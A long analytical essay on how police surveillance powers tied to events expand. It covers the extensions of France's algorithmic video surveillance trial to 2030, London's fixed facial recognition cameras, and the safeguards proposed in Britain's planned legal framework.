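Expanded police powers can be harmful even when a parliament openly approves them. In 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, which threatens protest far more than a few unauthorised alerts about street sellers would.

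### France: from 2025 to 2030

Parliament passed the 2023 Olympics law to have it ready for the Games, but never limited it to them. The trial continued for more than six months after the Paralympics closed, and prefects authorised the software for Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain matches, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026).

Legislators first tried to extend the trial through a transport-security bill, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension on procedural grounds in April 2025, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) recounts in a submission to the Council on another law. By then the trial had ended, and French police had no legal basis to use the software for at least ten months.

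Parliament then put the extension into the bill on the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps. The Sénat gave its final approval on 5 February 2026, according to its *Projet de loi relatif à l’organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2026). The new end date was 31 December 2027, more than two years before the Games used to justify the extension.

Véronique Riotton, who examined the security articles for the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, explained this mismatch in *Document faisant état de l'avancement des travaux* (Riotton, 2025). She pointed to Article 37-1 of the constitution, which allows experimental laws only "for a limited purpose and duration". She agreed with keeping the trial short for that reason, but admitted that the dates gave the impression that the software had nothing to do with the 2030 Games. The same bill took another measure from the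 2024 Games, security checks on temporary staff of transport companies, and made it permanent with slight changes.

The limit on the trial's duration lasted less than six months. In July 2026 parliament passed the RIPOST law, a package on everyday disorder best known for its measures on illegal raves, stunt riding and the misuse of nitrous oxide. Article 50 moved the end of the trial to 31 December 2030, so it now covers the Winter Games in February of that year. The original trial could last about 22 months after the law was signed, and the two extensions have added 69 months.

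La Quadrature du Net calls this a strategy of small steps that prevents any real public debate. Parliament did debate the extension. The Assembly removed the article from the bill, its members later voted on versions that would restore it, and legislators from both houses then negotiated the final wording. But the extension was one article out of more than 50, and it attracted little attention. The opening summary of RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026), a report on the Constitutional Council's ruling, mentions raves, stunt riding and driving bans for drug users, but not the cameras. Pouria Amirshahi, a member of the Assembly, called the whole bill rushed.

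### What Article 50 allows

La Quadrature du Net campaigns against the software, but its summary of the law's end date and new places matches the text that the Assemblée nationale published after the final vote. Its account of the new time limit is incomplete. It describes the limit as three months, renewable for as long as the threat lasts, but in the adopted text this applies only to places exposed to danger by exceptional circumstances. The rule for permanently exposed places is looser.

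| Where police use the software | Longest single authorisation | Authorisations needed to cover January 2027 to December 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| At an event and around it | One month, renewable | 48 |
| At a building or place exposed because of exceptional circumstances | Three months, renewable | 16 |
| At a building or place exposed permanently | As long as the site's CCTV authorisation, normally five years | 1 |

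A prefect must suspend an authorisation as soon as the conditions for it no longer hold. At an event, the monthly renewal requires the prefect to check whether they still do. Nothing requires that check at a permanently exposed building until the CCTV authorisation expires, which could easily be after the trial has ended.

The interior minister decides by ministerial order which buildings and places qualify. In early September 2026 the list was still unknown, according to La Quadrature du Net, which thinks it could affect every town in France. The wording would probably allow a large railway station, a cathedral or a synagogue, and the surrounding streets. Laurent Nuñez, the minister who would sign the first list, was the Paris police chief when his force tested the software at Vaires, so he knows its weaknesses first-hand. He has also championed it.

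A smaller change could affect protests. The 2023 law covered only sporting, recreational and cultural gatherings. Article 50 adds "events" without specifying what kind, provided that their size or circumstances expose them to terrorism or serious harm to people. A summit would now qualify, and a large demonstration might too, though a prefect would still have to give reasons.

The article does not change the rule that the software may look only for risks of terrorism or serious harm to people, and none of the amendments changes the ban on face matching. The French trial has therefore expanded in two of the four ways, in duration and in places. New functions would not necessarily need another vote, because a decree sets the list of incidents that the software may detect. Riotton wanted the government to adapt that list to the wide open spaces of the Alpine venues.

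The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August 2026 but struck out several provisions. The law's main measures survived, and the government has published it in the official gazette, according to Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d’azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026). La Quadrature du Net's summary, written after the ruling, still lists the 2030 date, the new places and the three-month limit, so the ruling evidently left the core of Article 50 in place.

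### Event data with a longer life

Under the RIPOST law, data from an event can outlast the temporary power to collect it. Article 44 allows police to set up number-plate readers temporarily to keep public order at particular events or large gatherings. The readers also photograph the people in the vehicles. Police may keep the data for a year. They may consult it freely for the first month, but after that investigators need a magistrate's authorisation, and the investigation must concern a disappearance, an unexplained death or an offence on a fixed list.

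That list includes terrorism and vehicle theft, but also tobacco smuggling, helping someone enter France illegally and dumping waste. A plate that police recorded outside a festival in June could therefore be used in a waste-dumping case the following spring. Parliament approved this use in advance, so it isn't function creep. But few festival-goers would guess that their plates could be used this way, and a sign about the plate readers would help little unless it also mentioned the year of storage. The law forbids face matching on these photographs.

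### Shoplifting and the Olympic precedent

Supporters of the software have also tried to give it a new purpose. A report to the Assemblée nationale on a separate bill proposed such software for shops at particular risk of assault and theft. It presented this as a continuation of the measures for the 2024 Games and the 2030 Games, which have yet to take place. In the version of the bill the Assemblée nationale adopted, the software would detect signs of a risk of theft.

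The Olympic trial is a poor precedent for the shop proposal. One reason the Constitutional Council accepted the trial was that a risk of theft wasn't enough to switch the software on. For the Games, parliament accepted automated analysis to prevent a massacre or a crush, and the shop proposal would extend it to a much less serious harm.

Paul Midy, who had sponsored the shop bill, then had its provisions added to the RIPOST bill in the lower house. A joint committee of both houses removed them on 20 July 2026, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Caure, Albertini and colleagues, 2026). Isabelle Florennes, who spoke for the senators, considered the provisions risky for privacy. Vincent Caure, her counterpart from the lower house, said he personally supported them.

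This shows that such powers do not always grow, but its practical effect is limited. La Quadrature du Net reports that many shops already use software that analyses customers' movements, although the Conseil d'État and the CNIL have found it unlawful.

### Is an extension how a trial should end?

Supporters of the software can answer that a trial is meant to lead to a decision, and that extending a tool that works is as legitimate as dropping one that fails. Mazaury, Vuibert and colleagues (2026) made this case in the lower house in *Amendement n°405*, arguing that the Olympic trial had shown the software was useful at large gatherings and that the 2023 safeguards remained fully in place. Their amendment fell, but parliament later adopted much the same extension.

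The evaluations don't support their account of the results. Riotton, who favoured continuing the trial, wrote that all of the reviews had found the software's full usefulness impossible to judge under the test conditions. The Assemblée nationale's law committee heard the same conclusion, and that the reason was that the organisers had too little time to choose the software and adjust its settings. The claim about safeguards is also too broad. The ban on face matching remains, but the Constitutional Council had also relied on the limits in time and place, and Article 50 loosens both.

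Sacha Houlié, a member of the lower house who had backed the Olympic trial, drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. He told the joint committee that the software mistakes headlights for fires, and homeless people asleep in metro stations for suspicious packages. He also argued that it works only alongside an exceptional number of police, as at the Games.

The Comité d'évaluation also found that the software could mistake people sitting beside their luggage for abandoned objects. But Houlié's point about police numbers conflicts with the committee, which found the software more useful at ordinary matches and concerts than at the Games. Both can be partly right, because the software adds little when there is an officer on every corner or when nobody is free to respond to an alert. It would be most useful somewhere between the two, but the trial didn't establish where.

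The Olympic trial was inconclusive, which was a good reason to run a better one. Riotton wanted the next round to involve users outside the Paris region and to take place partly in the Alps. She suggested the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, a firefighters' congress that autumn and the cycling world championships in August and September 2027, all before the 2027 end date. Parliament voted for an extension to 2030 when two of the three events had not yet happened, and members on both sides were still citing the Olympic trial.

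There is a better argument for the 2030 date. Running the software in a station for months would give operators the time to adjust it that they lacked at short events, and evaluators could compare the same place before and after. This justifies longer tests at a few sites, but it doesn't require an open list of buildings or authorisations that last as long as the CCTV does.

Almost any result could have led to an extension. If the software had clearly worked, parliament would have kept it, and when the results were unclear, parliament kept it to find out more. Only a clear failure would have been an argument for stopping, but the trial was too short to show either success or failure. Extending a trial is proper only if some realistic result would have ended it, and nobody had defined one.

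### Fixed cameras in London

British police's use of live facial recognition has no expiry date, because no statute granted them the power to use it. London police first tested the technology at Notting Hill Carnival, but routine street use made the cameras seem normal enough to return to the event in 2025.

After a six-month pilot in which facial recognition cameras were left in place on lampposts in Croydon, the Metropolitan Police planned to put cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Met Police Pushes Ahead With Facial Recognition Rollout* (2026). The force made this plan before parliament had passed the law that the government has promised. The West End includes Oxford Street, one of London's busiest shopping streets, so on ordinary days these cameras would scan crowds as large as those at many events.

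A camera on a lamppost works the same way as one on a van, but it can scan the same person far more often. If a van visits a street 12 days a year and a shop worker passes it twice on each of those days, the software scans the worker 24 times. A fixed camera running on all 250 of the worker's shifts would make 500 scans. Someone who resembles a face on the list, like the volunteer behind most of the false alerts in the Corsight test, would be wrongly flagged about 20 times as often.

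The London expansion is hard to call function creep because the force approves its own use of the technology. The West End may well meet the hotspot test in the force's policy, but the commissioner can rewrite that policy. In France, an extension at least leaves a record of votes, speeches and rejected clauses, while London's fixed cameras needed only an operational decision and a budget.

A British policy of October 2026 covers the use of live facial recognition in immigration enforcement, which is a new purpose for the technology. Overstaying a visa is different from being wanted for a stabbing, but the same cameras could be used to look for both groups. Only the photographs on the list would differ. If officials shared lists or cameras at an event, families with an undocumented member would have a strong reason to stay at home, even if the software never made a mistake.

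### Moscow after the World Cup

Moscow is the example critics of event surveillance cite most often. The city's network of face-matching cameras grew around the 2018 football World Cup, which Russia hosted. Police arrested Glukhin in the metro in 2019.

This sequence doesn't show that the World Cup caused what followed. Moscow had begun connecting street cameras to face-matching software in 2017, before the tournament, and a government that prosecutes a man over a cardboard figure would have wanted such a system anyway. At most, the tournament sped up the installation and gave it a purpose that few people would oppose.

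Moscow and Paris also differ in the limits on their systems, which matters more than the timing. In *Glukhin*, Russia pointed to no procedures limiting the cameras' use, so officers apparently faced no limits when they moved from football crowds to protesters. The French software can't identify anyone, so using it to identify protesters would require a different product and a change in the law. The Metropolitan Police's system lies between the two. It can already recognise faces, and it is mainly the force's policy that stops it from searching for protesters.

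### Where police lost or gave up a power

Event powers sometimes end. The French trial lapsed in March 2025, and police went without the software for the rest of that year. But it lapsed because of a missed deadline and a ruling on parliamentary procedure, not because anyone had concluded that police should stop using the software. Parliament restored the power as soon as it found a suitable bill.

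Legislators have also refused some requests. They dropped the shops and left out a phrase in the amendment by Mazaury and colleagues that would have listed public roads among the places eligible for permanent use. The adopted text covers roads only if they are near a listed building or serve an event. This power is narrower than its supporters wanted, but still wider than the one parliament granted in 2023.

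British police forces that have stopped using live facial recognition have done so mainly because it performed badly. The Metropolitan Police kept the cameras away from Notting Hill Carnival until 2025 after poor results in 2017, and Essex Police paused its system over possible bias. These decisions show that results can matter, but they are easy to reverse, and better software removes the reason for them. Boston's 2020 ban doesn't depend on error rates, so even if the software improved, city councillors would have to repeal the ban in public to lift it.

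## Which safeguards are proposed, and what would each one fix?

London's police can put facial recognition cameras on new streets without a vote, because no statute governs the technology. The British government intends to pass one. It outlined the rules on 4 November 2026, in its response to a public consultation, and will put them into a Police Reform Bill.

### The British plan

The rules will cover police and other public bodies that use biometrics, facial recognition "and similar technologies", according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that they will apply in England and Wales, to law enforcement and some safeguarding work. Ministers want the law to support the adoption of new surveillance tools as well as limit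 them.

The Home Office's announcement of the plan, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), contains the main limit. Police use must be proportionate and led by intelligence, and officers must believe that wanted people could be in the area. A crowd of a million almost certainly includes some wanted people, so the last condition alone would not have kept the cameras away from Notting Hill Carnival.

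The policing minister, Sarah Jones, gave an unpaid parking fine as an example of something police should not use the cameras for, according to TechRadar's *Civil liberty groups say the UK police's live facial recognition tech*. It is harder to decide whether police should use them to check on registered sex offenders, as officers did in 86 stops at Carnival. The announcement lists those stops among the technology's successes, so ministers evidently expect such checks to continue.

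A new independent watchdog will take over the work of existing oversight bodies. It will advise on standards, check that forces comply and warn ministers about new technologies. In extreme cases it can take enforcement action that could end with a court injunction barring a force from using the technology. An injunction takes time and a carnival lasts two days, so it would usually protect people only at the following year's event.

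The announcement describes the watchdog's power over forces but does not mention outside approval of individual operations. In London, a senior officer approves each one. William Webster, the government's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November but asked which oversight mechanisms would go in the act and which in a code of practice. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also asked how officials would measure necessity and proportionality, who would judge each technology, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. Much of the protection depends on those answers. Parliament has to vote to change an act, while the government intends to write the code itself, in consultation with the watchdog.

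Webster expects police to build facial recognition into body-worn cameras, drones and existing camera networks, and video analytics to transform ordinary CCTV. He considers it essential that Parliament can add technologies to the framework later. If crowd counting and incident detection are left out at first, police could keep using them under the present rules until then. JUSTICE (2026), a British law-reform charity, proposed a wider definition that would cover any police tool that monitors or draws inferences about "individuals or groups", including density alarms, from the start. That may be more regulation than counting people needs, but it would also cover software that tracks people by their clothes.

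Campaigners were more critical than Webster. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called the cameras "an indiscriminate tool" and said they undermined the presumption of innocence, according to *Sarah Jones sets new Uk Government Facial Recognition Safeguards for 2026* (Rhodes, 2026). She also said thousands of people had objected. The Home Office recorded 1,849 replies to the consultation, so her figure must include people who objected in other ways. The plan does not resolve her main objection, because a camera that follows every rule will still scan everyone who passes.

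### Shorter lists and protected places

Twelve organisations, including Big Brother Watch, Liberty and JUSTICE, have published what they consider the minimum protections, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. Police could use live facial recognition only when life is at risk, when looking for people they reasonably believe have committed serious crimes, or when searching for missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking. Police would have to show that the person they want will be at the location and that they have tried every other way of finding that person.

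Those last two conditions would shorten the list even without a cap. If an officer needed ten minutes to justify each name, a list of 18,700 people would take more than 3,100 hours. Police would therefore list a few dozen or a few hundred people whom they had good reason to expect. South Wales Police used lists of 400 to 800 people in its early operations, so short lists are practical.

A short watchlist would mainly help people whom police have no strong reason to stop. It would also keep police from using the van as a general identity check. The government's consultation asked whether facial recognition should be able to search passport and driving-licence photographs. With a hypothetical 50 million faces on the list, the software would make about 2,700 times as many comparisons per passer-by as it did at Carnival. At London's current threshold, it would wrongly flag roughly one passer-by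 in 100, compared with one in 270,000 now. Police would have to raise the threshold sharply, and would then miss more of the people they were looking for.

But the software has to scan a whole crowd even to find one person, so limiting the list does not answer the objection to scanning itself. The twelve organisations therefore also want to keep the cameras away from schools, places of worship, health centres, polling stations and protests. In the Home Office survey, most people accepted the cameras at protests but not around places of worship, so ministers would find it harder to win support for the protest rule. That rule would also be harder to draft, because it would need to cover nearby stations and the hours before and after a march, as well as the route. On the day of the "Unite the Kingdom" march, London's police probably had their cameras at King's Cross, a station that marchers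 could have used. A rule that covered only the route would have allowed that.

### Approval from outside the force

The twelve organisations want a judge or an independent authority to approve each operation, as EU law already requires. This would keep officers who want to use the cameras from also deciding whether the reasons are good enough. Weaker approval rules can fail to prevent this. In France, prefects authorised the Olympic software, but the prefect responsible in Paris is the chief of police, so the head of the force signed its authorisations.

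Judges could probably handle the applications. The Metropolitan Police ran 295 operations in the first 289 days of 2026, or about one a day. Police can fairly object that a judge would be too slow when a child has gone missing, but an emergency procedure would deal with that. Carnival takes place on the same weekend every year, so police could apply months ahead.

Outside approval works badly if the judge hears only from the police and approves every request. Publishing the number of refusals would help reveal this, as would having a lawyer argue against the police in a sample of cases. A force can easily drop an approval rule it wrote itself, so putting the rule in statute would keep it in place until Parliament changed it.

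### Accuracy tests and thresholds

The British government promises that independent testers will check all such technology for bias by age, sex and race. These tests protect people only if the police run the software at the settings the testers used, and an operator can change the match threshold in seconds. A legal minimum threshold would not solve this, because each company scores matches on its own scale. Parliament could instead set a maximum rate of false alerts for a watchlist of a given length.

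The limit would have to be much stricter than the College of Policing's suggested ceiling of one false alert per 1,000 faces. A ceiling of one in 100,000 would have allowed the Metropolitan Police about 46 false alerts up to mid-October 2026, or 1.6% of all its alerts. The force already has fewer, so the rule would not affect it but would restrict a force with worse software.

No threshold can guarantee equal treatment. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that Essex Police commissioned. The study found that a threshold strict enough to stop the software from wrongly identifying Black people also made it miss wanted people who were not Black more often. This can happen when one group's scores are higher for both strangers and true matches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Black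 people's scores are five points higher in both cases. A threshold that stops false alerts for Black passers-by might then find 90% of the Black people on the watchlist and 80% of everyone else on it. Lowering the threshold by five points would find 90% of everyone else, but Black passers-by would set off false alerts again.

Separate thresholds for each group would correct the unequal error rates, but the software would then have to guess the race of every passer-by. Better software can narrow the gap between groups. Until it does, a force has to choose which inequality to accept, and it should publish the figures for both. The Home Office calls its new algorithm for searching recorded footage "highly accurate and without bias", but nobody can check that claim unless the Home Office states the threshold and the type of error it refers to.

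### The officer who checks

British police rely heavily on an officer to check each alert. This check helps prevent arrests after false alerts, but it does much less to prevent stops. Officers questioned Shaun Thompson even though they already doubted he was the man on the watchlist.

Training officers to compare faces would help a little, but rules on what happens after the comparison would help more. Police forces could require officers to end a stop as soon as they doubt the match, and forbid them from demanding fingerprints based only on an alert. Under those rules, officers would have let Thompson go within minutes.

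A force can also test the officers who check alerts by slipping in some that it knows are false and counting how many they reject. Without this test, nobody can tell whether officers are judging the alerts themselves or just confirming the software's result. Officers may become less careful as the software improves, since someone who has seen 170 correct alerts in a row will expect the next one to be correct.

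### Deletion, logs and notice

Immediately deleting the numbers computed from faces that match nobody prevents police from building a record of who attended an event. The judges in *Bridges* called immediate deletion crucial, and London's police already delete these numbers. But if police or the venue keep ordinary video of the same entrance, an investigator can easily compute the numbers again and run face matching the next day. A deletion rule therefore has to cover the video too, or limit later searches of it. Passers-by also cannot see whether the software is set to delete, so an outside auditor needs access to the server.

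An access log records who searched for whom, when and for what reason. It mainly deters officers from looking up neighbours or former partners, and it lets investigators reconstruct suspicious searches. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the British government earlier suggested the new body could investigate misuse, hacking or unauthorised access to a technology. Such investigations depend on logs that the software writes automatically, because an operator who types the record by hand, as at Vaires, can leave something out. Forces should have to show that the log works before they switch the system on.

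Signs and advance notice let people take another route, complain or go to court. They fail when people do not notice or understand them, as the French posters showed, or when police publish an authorisation too late. A simple fix for late publication would be for authorisations to take effect only 48 hours after they are published, so that police could not announce one halfway through an event. People who have to pass the camera to get home cannot avoid it, however clear the sign is.

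### End dates and proper evaluation

An end date makes legislators reconsider a power, but French legislators have repeatedly extended their trial, which now runs to the end of 2030. The law could also name a result that would end the trial, such as fewer than half of the alerts being correct after six months of adjustment. Supporters who wanted to continue anyway would then have to explain publicly why the failure did not matter.

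Such a rule needs measurements that police rarely make, especially of missed detections. Facial recognition is straightforward to test. Police add volunteers to the watchlist and have them walk through the crowd as they normally would, while an independent team counts how many the software recognises. If it recognises 90 of 100 volunteers, the true rate is probably between 84% and 96%. With 400 volunteers, the range narrows to 87–93%. The National Physical Laboratory recruited about that many for its tests, so a large police force could afford to do the same every year or two. Asking the same 20 people to walk past repeatedly would be cheaper but less informative, because some faces are consistently harder to recognise.

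Evaluators also need to compare areas that have the cameras with similar areas that don't. The Home Office says that crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. If, hypothetically, crime also fell by 8% in similar town centres without the cameras, the cameras would explain at most a small part of Croydon's overall drop. A force could choose ten suitable areas, randomly pick five to get the cameras first, and compare crime in the two groups.

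### Cameras that can't recognise anyone

Police can also choose equipment that makes face matching difficult. This suits crowd safety well, because software can measure crowd density without facial detail.

A camera that points straight down shows heads and shoulders, which is enough for counting, but it covers only a small area. A camera five metres up with a 90-degree lens covers about 25 square metres at head height, so a square 100 metres across would need around 400 of them. Overhead cameras therefore suit gates, stairs and narrow alleys, where crushes are a particular danger, better than open ground.

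Blurring works with ordinary cameras. Software finds each face and blurs it before storing or displaying the picture, but it can miss faces. If it detects a given face in 95% of frames, someone in view for 100 frames will appear unblurred in about five of them, and one clear frame can be enough for a face recognition search. Tracking each person and keeping the blur in place between detections largely solves this. Police also have to avoid keeping an unblurred original, even a protected one, because whoever controls access to it could still decide to identify people.

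The most thorough measure is to count people inside the camera and send out only the results, not the pictures. A grid of 400 density figures per second would be enough for an alarm. But without pictures, the control room can't check whether an alert is real. At Vaires, operators needed the picture to tell an intruder from a branch. A camera could release a few seconds of blurred video only when an alarm goes off, which would keep most of the privacy and still let someone check.

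The measures differ most in how easily police could undo them.

| Measure | What it leaves possible | What it takes to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead camera | Following people by clothes or build | A crew has to move or replace the camera |
| Blurring before storage | Recognising people by clothes, companions or a missed face | A changed setting, for new footage only |
| Counting inside the camera | Counting a group that police want to watch | A remote software update |
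| Software without face matching | Copying the video into a program that has it | A new licence or a file transfer |

French law forbids face matching in the Olympic software, so in that case the last measure has legal as well as technical force. Without that law, it would be the weakest of the four. The CNIL's inquiry into Briefcam shows how few barriers there are to using face matching when a program already includes it.

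### Rules for cameras that officers wear or carry

On 20 November 2026, Big Brother Watch (2026) criticised a trial in which 100 London officers can photograph a person on the street and immediately search for their face. Chaggar again used the phrase "walking ID cards", which describes this use better than it describes camera vans, because the officer is trying to find out who someone is. She pointed out that people in Britain generally don't have to identify themselves to police unless they have broken the law.

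The group also says that Black and Asian people accounted for almost one in four uses of the same tool in South Wales, although they make up 7% of the population. Officers therefore scanned them about four times as often per head as everyone else. Resident population is an imperfect baseline because officers work mostly in busy city centres, but the gap is still large enough to take seriously. Calculating it required a record of whom officers scanned, which is the best argument for logging every search, including those that find no match.

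A log doesn't limit when police can search for someone's identity. A stricter rule would allow a search only when the officer already has the legal right to demand the person's name. Police could still identify someone they had arrested, or an unconscious casualty under a separate exception, but they couldn't scan people in a queue.

Smart glasses need separate rules because people nearby can't tell what the glasses are doing. A recording light helps only if it comes on whenever the camera is running, including when software analyses the picture without saving it. Manufacturers could wire the light to the camera's power supply so that no software update could turn off the light while the camera is running. Even then, few people in a crowd would notice a small light from several metres away. A bright vest, like those police camera staff wore at a Delhi protest, would work better.

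A ban on face matching in police glasses needs careful wording because the matching usually happens on a phone or a server. A rule against glasses "with facial recognition" would not cover ordinary camera glasses that send pictures to a separate program. Police should instead forbid any face search on images from a worn camera, except to investigate a specific crime afterwards. The servers that run the searches could enforce this by rejecting images from those devices, which would make breaking the rule harder than switching on an app.

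### A ban, or no new law at all

Some organisations favour prohibition over regulation. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls for prohibiting facial recognition in most cases and restricting the rest to very specific circumstances. One argument for banning live scanning in public places is that police check everyone to find a few people, and no safeguard changes that. Another is that its use has expanded in the past. Police can quietly change thresholds, lists and deletion settings, and once a city has paid for the cameras, each later extension costs little. A ban is also easier to monitor, because any live facial recognition camera on the street would be a breach.

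The best argument against a ban is that it gives up real benefits to prevent harms that Parliament might prevent in other ways. The 2025 Carnival cameras found a man whom police had sought for ten years, and a total ban would also stop police using such cameras to search for an abducted child. Most people would want an exception for that search, but allowing it would keep the cameras, watchlists and trained operators in place. The disagreement is then about whether a short list of exceptions would stay short, and the French extensions give advocates of a ban good reason to doubt it. But Parliament can repeal a ban as easily as it can loosen a limit, so a ban's main advantage is that repealing it would attract more attention than adding a line to a code of practice.

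Others could argue that Britain needs no new law. The High Court has upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy, and equality, human-rights and data-protection law already apply. Even the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* accepted that police could already use facial recognition within a legal framework. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) says data-protection law must stay central to any new framework. A badly written statute could also authorise searches that police now hesitate to run.

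But the High Court ruled on only one force's policy. Thirteen of the 43 forces have used live facial recognition, Computer Weekly reports, and Webster has seen them work in different ways. Someone who lives in one county and watches football in another can't be expected to read both forces' policies. Existing law also leaves the commissioner free to rewrite the policy the court approved. A statute would at least fix the main limits in public.

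Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University, suggests a layered approach in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026). Parliament would set the general rules, the oversight and the key safeguards, and secondary legislation would fill in the detail for each technology. This would keep up with new products better than a single act. But ministers could move the difficult decisions into secondary legislation, which Parliament examines less closely. Parliament itself should set the rules on who may go on a watchlist and who approves an operation.

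### What thirty people decided

Jorgensen and colleagues tested how people with different stakes in policing would draw these lines. They held a one-day workshop with 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives who work against racial bias, and four academics. About half of the participants belonged to ethnic minorities. They received short information sheets on 13 uses of AI in policing, from recruitment to facial recognition. Mixed groups then discussed each use and rated it green for low risk, amber for acceptable only in specific contexts with rigorous checks, or red for unacceptable.

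All three groups that recorded a rating for live facial recognition chose amber, with conditions stricter than current practice. They wanted police to look only for people linked to "high-harm crime", not minor offences such as cannabis use. They also wanted checks for bias in both the watchlist and the software, openness about who is on the list and where the cameras go, published results, human oversight and community consultation. The Metropolitan Police has not published which offences led to its facial recognition arrests at Carnival, so the amber ratings should not be read as approval of that operation.

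The groups were much more hostile to software that predicts who will reoffend. All four groups that rated it chose red, and they objected to the idea itself, not to how police carry it out. The groups split between amber and red on two other uses: predicting who will become a victim and advising whether to continue an investigation. Jorgensen and colleagues say participants rejected all three uses outright, but their table supports that only for predicting reoffending.

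The researchers had asked the groups to focus on racial bias, but participants also kept asking whether each tool works, whether it brings a real benefit and whether everyone shares in that benefit. The same questions apply to any surveillance system at a large event, including crowd counting, which was not among the 13 uses.

The sample limits what the ratings can show. The organisers recruited mostly through the network behind the police's plan on race, so participants had already chosen to work with the police, and one of them noted that young people were missing. Half the participants were police, and some community representatives at first needed encouragement to speak up. The groups formed their view of facial recognition before Essex Police paused its cameras in March 2026, so they never had to decide what to do when stopping false alerts for one group means missing more wanted people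 from another.
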